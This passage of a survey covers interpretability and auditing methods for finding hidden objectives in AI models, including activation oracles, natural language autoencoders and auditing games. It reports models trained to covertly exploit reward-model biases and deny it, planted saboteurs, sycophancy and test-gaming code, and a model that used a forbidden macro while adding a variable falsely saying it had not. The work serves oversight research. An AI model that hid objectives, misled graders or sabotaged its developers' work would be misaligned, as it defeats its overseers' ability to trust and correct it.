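Turner also made a "top-right vector" by altering a maze so that a path led to the top-right corner of the image, then subtracting the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner, including in some mazes where it would normally have stopped short. Subtracting it did not keep the mouse away from the corner. When he added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Very large multiples of the top-right vector left the mouse unable to navigate.

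### Whether the edits changed a belief or an objective

Mini and colleagues present these edits as changes to the mouse's goals. A reader of their original forum post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation when it might only encode where the mouse believes the cheese is. The reply was that the motivation includes the whole computation that attracts the mouse to the cheese, so changing the mouse's belief about the cheese's location changes part of its motivation.

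If an objective is the criterion for choosing actions, the cheese edits look more like changes to a belief than to an objective. The forum post describes the channels as carrying information about the cheese's location to the circuits that steer the mouse toward it. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The edited mouse also tended to ignore a false cheese signal far from its usual route, much as it ignores real cheese there. The edits therefore don't seem to have changed how the mouse weighs the cheese against the corner.

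The top-right vector is harder to classify. Mini and colleagues suggest that it raises the priority of going to the corner, but it comes from a difference in the walls, so it might instead make the network detect an open path at a particular place. One of Turner's examples supports this second explanation. When he added the vector from a small maze in a much larger one, the mouse went to the middle of the larger maze. A small maze fills only part of the image, so its top-right corner could easily lie near the middle of a larger maze. If the vector had raised the priority of top-right corners, the mouse should have gone to the larger maze's top-right corner.

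This network has no memory and computes each move from the current picture, so it may have no sharp division between beliefs and goals. One test for a false belief also doesn't work on it. In that test, a researcher removes the edit when the mouse arrives and checks whether the mouse leaves for the real cheese. If it does, this proves little, because edits to activations have no lasting effect in a network without memory.

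Unlike probes, the experiments still show an overseer that the mouse acts on the information in these channels. They also show that it seeks cheese rather than avoids it, because it moves towards the edited location. But editing the cheese channels can only send the mouse to a different place, whereas swapping the planner's weights would make it pursue gems wherever they are.

### Looking for the objective in a change of weights

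In *Trying to isolate objectives*, Jose tried to find where an agent's weights hold its objective. He gave a trained network a brief second round of training on a new reward, hoping that this would mostly change its objective. Let $M_A$ be the weights before the second round and $M_B$ the weights after it.

That hope would be reasonable for Colognese's planner, because changing its evaluation function is enough to change all its moves. But a network that has learned fixed rules for choosing moves needs new rules when the reward changes, and those rule changes will also appear in $M_B - M_A$. Jose now thinks his network probably didn't work like the planner. He adds that the second round may have made parts of the world model more detailed, compressed others, or given the network new ways of reasoning.

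His attempt to reverse the change used the weights

$$M_B^* = M_A - (M_B - M_A) = 2M_A - M_B$$

Even after he briefly retrained it on the first reward, the agent showed no sign of avoiding the second.

For the reversal to work, the objective would have to depend linearly on the weights. Suppose, for example, that the strength of a mouse's attraction to the gem is the product of two weights in successive layers. After the first round, both weights are 0.1, so the attraction is 0.01. The second round raises both to 1.1, so the attraction becomes 1.21. Subtracting the change of 1 from the first-round weights makes both $-0.9$. Their product is 0.81, so the mouse is still attracted to the gem. Jose's result therefore doesn't rule out that the change in weights contained information about the objective.

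Jose suggests training many copies of $M_A$, each on a different second reward, and averaging the resulting changes, but he has not tested this remedy. If the rewards have little in common, changes unrelated to the objective might cancel out. He thinks the difficulty is mainly noise, which enough averaging could reduce.

However, averaging might cancel the changes to the objective, because each new reward pushes it in a different direction. The changes that weaken the habits that served the first reward would remain, because every copy has to make them. The researcher could instead average the sizes of the changes and ignore their signs. This might show where the objective is, but then the noise wouldn't cancel either.

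### Reading the effects of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, had more success by comparing activations. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and it is narrow when all the examples concern one subject. They studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned language models:

- 20 had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes.
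- 6 had learned to give bad advice, such as risky investment tips.
- 6 had learned to give hints about a secret word.
- 1 had acquired a love of cats from training on lists of numbers.

The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. They subtracted the original's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences for each of the first five tokens, which are words or parts of words. They used a method that translates this average difference into related words. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about a cosy cat coffee.

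They then gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model's fine-tuning was about. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 roughly meant that the agent had found the general subject. An agent that had these results and could also send five prompts to the models scored at least 2 on 91% of the models and at least 4 on 30%. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no information about activations reached those scores on only 39% and 1%.

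Minder and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models use the difference. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations $h_{\text{ft}}$ that lies along the average difference $\delta$ with the corresponding part of the original activations $h_{\text{base}}$:

$$\tilde{h} = P h_{\text{base}} + (I - P) h_{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\delta \delta^{T}}{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

The matrix $P$ keeps the part of the activations that lies along $\delta$, and $I - P$ keeps the rest. The researchers tested the edit this way on three models, and it made each one worse at predicting its fine-tuning text, by more than comparison edits did. Two of the models also got better at predicting unrelated text. The researchers conclude that the difference is probably a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can do well by always making text about cakes more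 likely.

This limits how much the method can help with ordinary models. Broad training, such as turning a language model into a chat assistant, left little or no readable trace. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples made the traces much weaker, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject of the fine-tuning. Mixing in unrelated text also sometimes made the model learn the false facts less well. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models that acquire a behaviour through ordinary training.

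The "finetuning objective" that the agent identified is also not an objective in the sense of a criterion for choosing actions. Training a model to believe false facts about cakes doesn't give it an outcome to pursue. The cat-loving model comes closer because it acquired a preference, but the researchers tested their edit by measuring how well models predict text, not which outcomes they choose. To find an objective this way, researchers could apply the method to an agent before and after a change of reward, then edit the difference and check whether the edited agent pursues a different outcome.

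### Retargeting the search

If researchers could reliably change an agent's objective, they could use the same edit to align it. This is Wentworth's proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Besides a general-purpose search inside the AI, the proposal assumes the natural abstraction hypothesis, which in this context means that the AI will have concepts close to the ones people use, including the concept of whatever we want it to pursue. Researchers would then:

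1. Find the AI's internal concept of the desired target, such as what its user intends.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it pursues that concept.

Wentworth says the proposal's main advantage is that it eliminates the inner alignment problem. Developers would set the objective directly instead of hoping that training had produced the right one. He also likes its simplicity, since most of the ways it could fail are easy to see.

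The proposal leaves open what the target should be. Wentworth doesn't think it is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He thinks researchers will probably have to write the target in the AI's own concepts, and he guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express than "human values". They would probably also need to retarget the search repeatedly during training, so that an AI with the wrong target doesn't become capable before they correct it.

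Shah doubts that dangerous systems will contain such a search, and objects that the proposal needs very good interpretability tools to work at all. He prefers methods that can use partial results. In debate, for example, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and one could point out that the other is thinking about making pathogens even if nobody can find that AI's search process. Wentworth had already accepted in his post that either assumption could fail, but argued that this would probably damage many other alignment schemes too. If dangerous intelligence requires a retargetable search, a system without one might not be very dangerous.

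Having the right concept may not be enough for an AI to pursue it well. The commenter who raised the example of Stockfish also pointed out that an AI might understand human values but be unable to estimate well how its actions would affect them in the long run. It would have to learn how to do this after its search had been retargeted.

Mini and colleagues redirected a trained agent by changing a few activations, but this gives the proposal only limited support. The change altered the apparent location of the agent's existing target, and the researchers did not have to find a search process to make it.

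### When a concept is too vague to point at

The proposal also requires a concept precise enough to target, which training may not produce. A network learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires. Suppose a mouse trains in mazes where the star is the only yellow object and the only pointed one. It might form a single concept that covers both features. If someone retargets its search to this concept, the mouse will go to the star every time.

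The mouse then keeps learning in mazes with yellow gems and red stars. Its old concept could develop into "yellow thing" or "pointed thing", and the edit doesn't determine which. This is the pointer resolution problem, and it arises even if the researchers know exactly what they mean by "star", because the edit can only point to what the mouse has already learned. The same could happen to an AI whose concept of human wellbeing works for familiar cases but not for ones nobody has imagined yet.

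The four steps of a good test wouldn't reveal this, because the edited mouse would reach the predicted target efficiently, with its beliefs unchanged, in every maze like those it trained on. A researcher would need to use mazes that separate colour from shape and repeat the test as the mouse learned more.

Developers could instead retarget the search throughout training, so that the concept becomes more precise as the AI's knowledge grows. They would need training signals that specify the target well. If the signals were only a rough proxy, the AI might develop a more precise concept of the proxy rather than of the target.

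## Translating activations into statements about objectives

A probe can find only targets listed in advance. Researchers have therefore trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences, which can refer to unlisted targets.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that researchers fine-tune to take activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, developed the method from earlier versions that answered narrower questions. The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a row of placeholder tokens and a question in plain English. The activations come from a subject model, the model that the researchers want to understand. After the oracle's second layer, they add each subject activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at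 the matching placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The fraction keeps only the direction of $v_i$, and the factor in front gives it the same length as $h_i$. This puts activations from any layer, or differences between two models' activations, on the same scale. The oracle then writes its answer as text.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

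- Questions about a conversation's system prompt, the instructions that set how an assistant behaves, such as what tone it should take.
- Yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true.
- Passages of text in which the oracle receives the activations for a few tokens and has to predict up to 20 tokens before or after them.

All these activations came from ordinary models. The researchers then applied the oracles, without further training, to models fine-tuned to conceal something. In one test, 20 versions of the model Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, a model followed instructions hidden in an encoded string, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On one of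 the three secret-keeping tasks, however, the oracle did worse than a method that used no activations and had the model continue a user's message that began "The secret is".

The secret word is close to what Colognese calls internal target information, because the model needs it to choose hints that lead the user to the right word. Other tests had less to do with objectives. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. When asked questions such as what the person's favourite food was, the oracle's accuracy was about 14% for three open models (up from 5% without oracle training) and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These scores are low, but the facts weren't in the prompt, so the oracle can't have been just reconstructing the prompt.

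The researchers also gave the oracle the activation differences that Minder and colleagues had used to study narrow fine-tuning. With the oracle, the auditing agent scored about 2 out of 5 on average, enough to identify the general subject of the fine-tuning. It scored about the same with Minder and colleagues' method, which needs tuning for each task, while the oracle does not.

### Wrong answers and blind spots

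Oracles often guess wrong, and their answers don't show how reliable they are. To find a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on 6,000 secret-word samples each. When the oracles answered freely, they named the right word 22% to 43% of the time. Asking them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 didn't help. One oracle answered 100 almost every time, and another gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong.

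Asking an oracle the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up was a better guide to whether the answer was correct than the oracle's own confidence rating. The researchers compared the two methods using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Agreement between repeated answers scored 0.72 to 0.89, while the oracles' own ratings scored 0.40 to 0.53.

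The best method was to compare the probabilities that the oracle gave to the 20 possible words. This raised accuracy to between 53% and 65%, with an AUROC above 0.92 for every oracle. For example, an oracle might give a probability of 0.5 to "secret", which is not one of the 20 words, 0.2 to "gold", and 0.1 to the other 19 words together. It will probably write "secret" if it answers freely, but "gold" gets a probability of 0.67 when only the 20 words are compared.

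But this requires a list of candidates, and oracles were supposed to make such a list unnecessary. Torrielli and colleagues think the hardest case is the one with no list and no labelled examples. They also think it is the most important case for auditing, because someone looking for a hidden objective has neither. Jakkli and colleagues, whom they cite, found that about half of an oracle's free-form answers on safety tasks were too generic to check.

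Training an oracle on the activations of the model under investigation can make it worse at revealing what that model hides. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained an oracle on each copy. For models that were trained only on the word game and would give hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B recovered the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on models hiding the same word. Every oracle did worse on models trained to refuse questions about the word, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

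A linear probe could still read the word from the activations of the oracles that failed to name it. Undoing the fine-tuning in a band of the oracle's middle layers made the word more likely to appear in its answers. Bersia and Gaintseva did not identify the exact cause. One plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the word because it was present in the activations throughout training but was almost never part of the right answer. An oracle could learn to ignore a permanent objective for the same reason. An overseer could avoid the problem by using an oracle trained on an earlier version of the model, provided that version didn't already have the objective.

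### Natural language autoencoders

Many of an oracle's training examples need answers that researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by checking descriptions against the activations themselves. They make two copies of the subject model. The verbaliser turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor, which receives only those paragraphs, tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the error

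$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $h$ is an activation scaled to length 1, $z$ is the text that the verbaliser $AV$ writes about it, and $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt to rebuild it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a smaller error.

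The paper reports the fraction of variance explained in whole activations. This is $R^2$, the same score used for full-image probes. The trained autoencoders explain 60% to 80% of the variance.

If the verbaliser and reconstructor start as plain copies of the subject model, the verbaliser writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learned to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This training alone explained 30% to 40% of the variance. It also means the verbaliser starts out imitating another model's guesses about what the subject is "thinking".

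### Auditing a model with a hidden motivation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model was first trained on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It then learned to act on 47 of them and conceal why. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded only if it established that the model knew it was exploiting these biases, and not if it merely noticed a behavior such as adding chocolate to recipes.

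The researchers compared auditors with different combinations of tools, including conversations with the model, searches of its training data, natural language autoencoders, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations into rarely active features. They trained both kinds of autoencoder on generic text that did not include the invented documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools.

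The sparse autoencoders found individual biases but not the motive that connected them. The natural language autoencoders helped auditors link a behaviour to its motive, which an overseer needs to identify an objective, but did not help them find more of the odd behaviours. They also raised win rates for auditors who could search all the training data. When auditors could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well by itself and the natural language autoencoders did not improve results.

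Even with the autoencoders, the auditors failed at least 85% of the time when they couldn't see the training data. The result also depended on the layer. An autoencoder trained just before the middle of the network produced text about reward-model biases, while the text from one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not reward models. The subject model had also been trained on plain-English text about its motive before it learned to act on it. An agent that acquired an objective from rewards alone might have no such description for a verbaliser to use.

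### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. In one case the verbaliser's text mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before the conversation contained any plausible reason for it. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples.

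Anthropic also looked for signs that the model suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. The company reports such signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although the model never voiced suspicion in that test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations.

Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked their measure by trying to change that belief. Adding a vector associated with being tested raised the measure, and subtracting it lowered the measure. Rewriting the tests to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged. The absolute figures are less trustworthy. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure was lower than the share of runs in which the model openly voiced suspicion, apparently because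 the researchers read the activations at only 50 tokens in each run.

Knowing whether an agent suspects a test helps an overseer decide how far to trust its good behaviour, but that suspicion is a belief rather than an objective. The audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, includes a case that comes closer to revealing an objective. The model had to complete a task without using macros, but it used one anyway and added a variable stating that it had not. The verbaliser described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, a purpose the model's own output never mentioned.

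### Why good reconstruction does not make the text true

Verbalisers invent details. For a passage about Korean history, one named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were right more often than specific ones, and that statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable. The rate of false statements stayed about the same during training, even as reconstruction improved.

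A false statement can help with reconstruction. For example, a statement that names the wrong Korean chronicle still helps the reconstructor produce an activation suited to Korean history. On average, deleting a true statement harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual statements were true.

Text can explain most or all of the variance in an agent's activations while omitting or reversing the agent's goal. Suppose an activation has two independent parts. One is 3 or −3 depending on the topic, and the other is 1 if the agent wants to reach a star and −1 if it wants to avoid it. If each part takes its two values equally often, the topic contributes a variance of 9 and the goal a variance of 1. Text that gives the topic but omits the goal explains 90% of the variance. Text that gives the topic but always reverses the goal could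 explain 100%, because the reconstructor can learn to treat "avoid" as "reach" and vice versa.

Such a complete reversal is unlikely in practice, because both copies start out using words in their normal senses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked for private codes by paraphrasing the text, reordering its points and translating it into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. But these checks would not detect a reversed goal, because the rewritten text would still describe the goal in reverse.

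A better check is to edit the text and observe which way the agent's behaviour changes. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text about the prompt and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations at a single token made odd answers more common, and did so more effectively than adding a random vector. The text therefore seems to have been right about the direction of the incentive, although the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the setup. But the edit changed what the model took to be rewarded rather than its tendency to pursue rewards.

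The verbaliser could also fail to mention a permanent objective. If the objective adds the same numbers to every activation, the reconstructor can learn to add them back regardless of the text, so mentioning the objective does not improve the reconstruction. In the hidden-motivation test, the verbaliser did mention the motive, most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn. This suggests that the motive's effect on the activations varied.

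### Training a model to report on itself

Researchers can also train a model to answer honestly when asked about its objectives. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each, the user asks a school-level factual question, the model gives a right or wrong answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the model replies honestly. None of the conversations involves a hidden objective.

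The researchers then gave the model an ordinary task and a hidden objective, which its system prompt told it to keep secret. For example, while arranging travel for a conference, it had to book only American Airlines flights, although they were far more expensive. Afterwards, they asked it whether it had a hidden objective. The model always denied having one without the fine-tuning, but its answers had an F1 score of 0.98 with it. A score of 1 would mean that it admitted every hidden objective and never confessed to one it didn't have.

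Li and colleagues divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as revealed only if it came up in at least five of ten interrogations. The fine-tuned model's answers revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the original model's answers revealed none. Giving the model a harmless decoy objective to disclose made no difference on three of the four tasks.

Part of this may be disobedience rather than honesty. When a system prompt conflicted with a user's request, the fine-tuned model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think disobedience probably contributed but was not the main cause. Their result also concerns objectives that the model could read in its prompt. They point out that a model might learn to pursue an objective during training without being able to put it into words.

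*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trains for accurate self-description more directly. It adds an "observer" role to the model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the assistant's weights, but its answers never enter the assistant's context. The researchers first train it to predict what the assistant will do, and to explain traits, such as talking like a pirate, that came from a system prompt it can't see. They then use reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions, including predictions about how changing the prompt would affect the assistant's behaviour. They check the predictions by running the assistant.

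The observer was tested on five kinds of behaviour, such as cheating on coding tasks and changing an ethical judgement to agree with the user. AUROC here is the chance that a method scores a case with the behaviour higher than one without it.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, without a separate observer role | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest in general | 0.864 |
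| A different, more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row is evidence that sharing weights with the assistant helps. It doesn't establish that the observer reports on internal states, since the observer might just have learned to predict the assistant's behaviour well, and the paper leaves this open. The observer's advantage also depends on how it answers. When it reasoned before stating a probability, its AUROC fell to 0.823, about the same as that of a much larger model reading the transcript.

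All the tests had yes-or-no answers, and the cheating test contained only 40 cases. The researchers did not score the observer's free-form answers or test the observer on models trained to have hidden objectives, such as those in AuditBench, a benchmark for auditing methods. We therefore can't infer from its scores whether it could name an objective. Because the observer and the assistant share weights, training that gave the assistant a bad objective might also make the observer less reliable.

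### A topic or an objective

Suppose one of these methods produces the sentence "The model is trying to reach the star." The activations might come from an agent that wants the star, from one that expects a rat to go there, or from one reading a story about someone trying to reach it. As with probes, an overseer could give the model a different task about the same maze. If the sentence appears just as often, it probably reflects the topic rather than the model's objective.

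A statement translated from activations should also predict what the agent does. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* gives a test that anyone can run to check whether a model has an objective it wouldn't admit to. Given a candidate goal and a type of situation, a language model writes situations of that type. Another model then judges whether the tested model's responses advance the goal, and whether the tested model denies pursuing it when asked directly. In Transluce's example, the tested model has to do each more than 60% of the time to count as having such an objective. Text from an oracle or autoencoder could supply the candidate goals, so nobody would have to list them in advance.

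This test distinguishes pursuing a goal from merely mentioning it, but the agent might still be pursuing the goal as a means to something else. An agent that recognised the test might also behave differently. The overseer could therefore edit the goal in the text, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited "reward", and check whether the agent pursues the new goal while keeping its beliefs and skills. This would test for several of the properties that distinguish an objective from other internal structure.

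A good test would also include cases where an agent with the objective should behave differently from one that has only learned the observed habits. The version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the hidden motivation had learned to act on 47 of the 52 biases it had read about. It should also act on the other five if it was pursuing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, but it would have no particular reason to do so if it had only acquired those 47 habits.

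## Testing detection on models with planted objectives

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could score their auditors only because they knew the model's motivation. Nobody knows this about an ordinary model, so researchers test detection methods with auditing games. One team trains a model to have a hidden property, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. Researchers often call a model trained for this purpose a model organism.

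### Colognese's version of the game

Colognese adapted auditing games to high-level interpretability. In his version, a Blue Team claims that its method can do something specific, such as identify a model's objective. A Red Team designs a pass-fail test of that claim, and a judge checks that the Blue Team uses its method to pass, since there is often an easier way. For example, the Red Team might train several maze-solving models to head for different objects and ask the Blue Team to identify each model's target. The Blue Team could answer correctly by running the models and watching where they go, but that wouldn't test its method.

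Whenever the Blue Team passes, the Red Team makes the test harder. It might train one chess model to capture the king and another to capture the queen, because these goals are correlated and harder to tell apart. It might also test for one feature of an objective, such as its time horizon. One model could collect objects for as long as it runs, while another collects them until a certain time and then moves at random. A good method should identify the model with the shorter horizon and, ideally, its length.

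Colognese wanted the game to measure whether a method works in the worst case, including on models its designers have never seen. With a fixed benchmark, researchers could develop a method that works only on that benchmark's models. A Red Team that keeps looking for failures gives them a reason to build a more general method.

He also saw that the Red Team has to know the right answer, but it is hard to be sure what is inside a model without the tool being tested. The team can sometimes infer the answer from behaviour, since a chess model that wins is probably doing some kind of optimisation. Showing that a model lacks a property is harder, because even a network that plays random legal moves might use optimisation to produce them.

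Objectives raise the same problem. If a Red Team trained a mouse with the cheese always in the top-right corner, the mouse might learn to go to that corner rather than to the cheese. A Red Team that had recorded the objective as "cheese" would then mark the correct answer wrong. The Red Team needs its own evidence that the model acquired the planted objective.

### A model trained to please reward models

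In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) had four teams of people audit a language model with a planted objective: to give whatever answers reward models would score highly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' test used the same objective. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about reward models' biases, then used example answers and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit those biases covertly.

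In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B with the same documents. One of the biases described in those documents is that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, so hiding the objective is a way of pursuing it.

The replication also provides evidence that the model acquired an objective as well as a set of habits. The researchers left five biases out of the training that taught the model to exploit biases, and it exploited those five too. A version trained only on high-scoring answers generalised less well to the five biases than one trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Models trained on the same documents can therefore differ in how much of their behaviour a single objective explains.

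Three of the four teams in Marks and colleagues' study found the objective. The model's behaviour gave some clues. It revealed something about reward-model biases 1.2% of the time when it wrote the user's next message instead of its own reply, and 11.4% of the time when it continued a text about an assistant's strange behaviour. In the replication, both techniques almost never worked on the final model, so these clues depend on how thoroughly a model has learned to hide its objective.

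Training data can be more revealing, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' AI auditors did well just by searching the invented documents.

The teams also used sparse autoencoders. Marks and colleagues trained theirs on text that included the invented documents, which may have made the relevant features easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues used a standard sparse autoencoder and found a single feature that was active when the model exploited very different biases, such as recommending films, using unnecessary decimal points and telling people to vote. The feature was also active on the invented documents. We would expect this if one internal criterion produced all these behaviours.

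An outside auditor might still have missed the feature. The researchers found it by adding up activations over the prompts they had used to train the model, which an auditor might not have. In the original Llama model, the same feature is active mainly on technical text, including chemistry, so its usual meaning would not have pointed clearly to reward models. The researchers didn't run a new auditing game and say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

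### From human teams to AI auditors

Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, so later games use AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel.

People may still notice things that an agent misses. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to evade an audit. An agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of these models and two harmless ones. A human auditor used the agent's results to classify all five models correctly within two hours.

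The agent's reports and average scores pointed to only one of the saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of conversations, many of which showed other kinds of erratic behaviour. The audit didn't use activations, so it shows that behaviour alone can be enough to detect sabotage when a model makes no effort to conceal it. It also shows that an auditor can find evidence of sabotage and still fail to identify the saboteur.

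### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and the other half from documents that describe it.

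All 56 models were also trained not to confess, and this training was more effective for half of them. In a summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this training, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations to about 9%. The more effective training reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It talks to a model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if another language model judges that any of the ten is right. The researchers tried 13 configurations, one with chat alone and 12 with chat and another tool. They ran each one 16 times on each of the 56 models, so each configuration's success rate comes from 896 runs.

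With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best results came from black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. The most successful tool uses a second language model to write many varied pieces of plain text, which the audited model continues without the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. When the agent wrote the texts itself, it did about as well as with chat alone.

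The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. Their average effect depended on how the audited model had been trained:

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confessing | Success with white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
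|---|---|---|
| Documents | Less effective | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Less effective | Stayed at about 34% |
| Documents | More effective | Fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | More effective | Fell by 3.8 percentage points |

Models trained more effectively against confessing were generally harder to audit. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest class (first row) and 22.2% for the hardest (last row). In the hardest class, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

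White-box tools helped with some behaviours. One model in the easiest class was sceptical about regulating AI, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Two black-box tools did slightly better, with 15 runs each.

None of the white-box tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. A black-box tool that had the model write users' messages worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version of this model and 14 on another. The invented users often said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the model treated such people.

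The comparison was somewhat unfair to three of the white-box tools. The sparse autoencoder, the activation oracle and the logit lens always returned results from the same 50 general prompts, and the agent couldn't choose others, whereas it could give the best black-box tools a hint about what to try. If a behaviour appears only when the user works at Anthropic, activations from general prompts may contain little trace of it. The results therefore show that these white-box tools were less useful as the researchers set them up, but not how useful they would be if the agent could choose the prompts.

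### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool's output without the agent. They asked a language model that knew the hidden behaviour whether the output was strong evidence for that behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but didn't help the agent find the behaviour, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Agents often underuse their tools. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have a model continue plain text, it never did so. A tool can also help the agent find some objectives but distract it from others. When the agent could read the results of Petri, an automated system for testing models in conversation, it identified models that defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it identified models with strong views on animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60, because it relied on Petri's results and did less testing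 of its own.

Even when the agent notices the right evidence, it may not understand what the evidence means. One model wrote code that only appeared to solve impossible problems. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which were a good clue. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for the behaviour.

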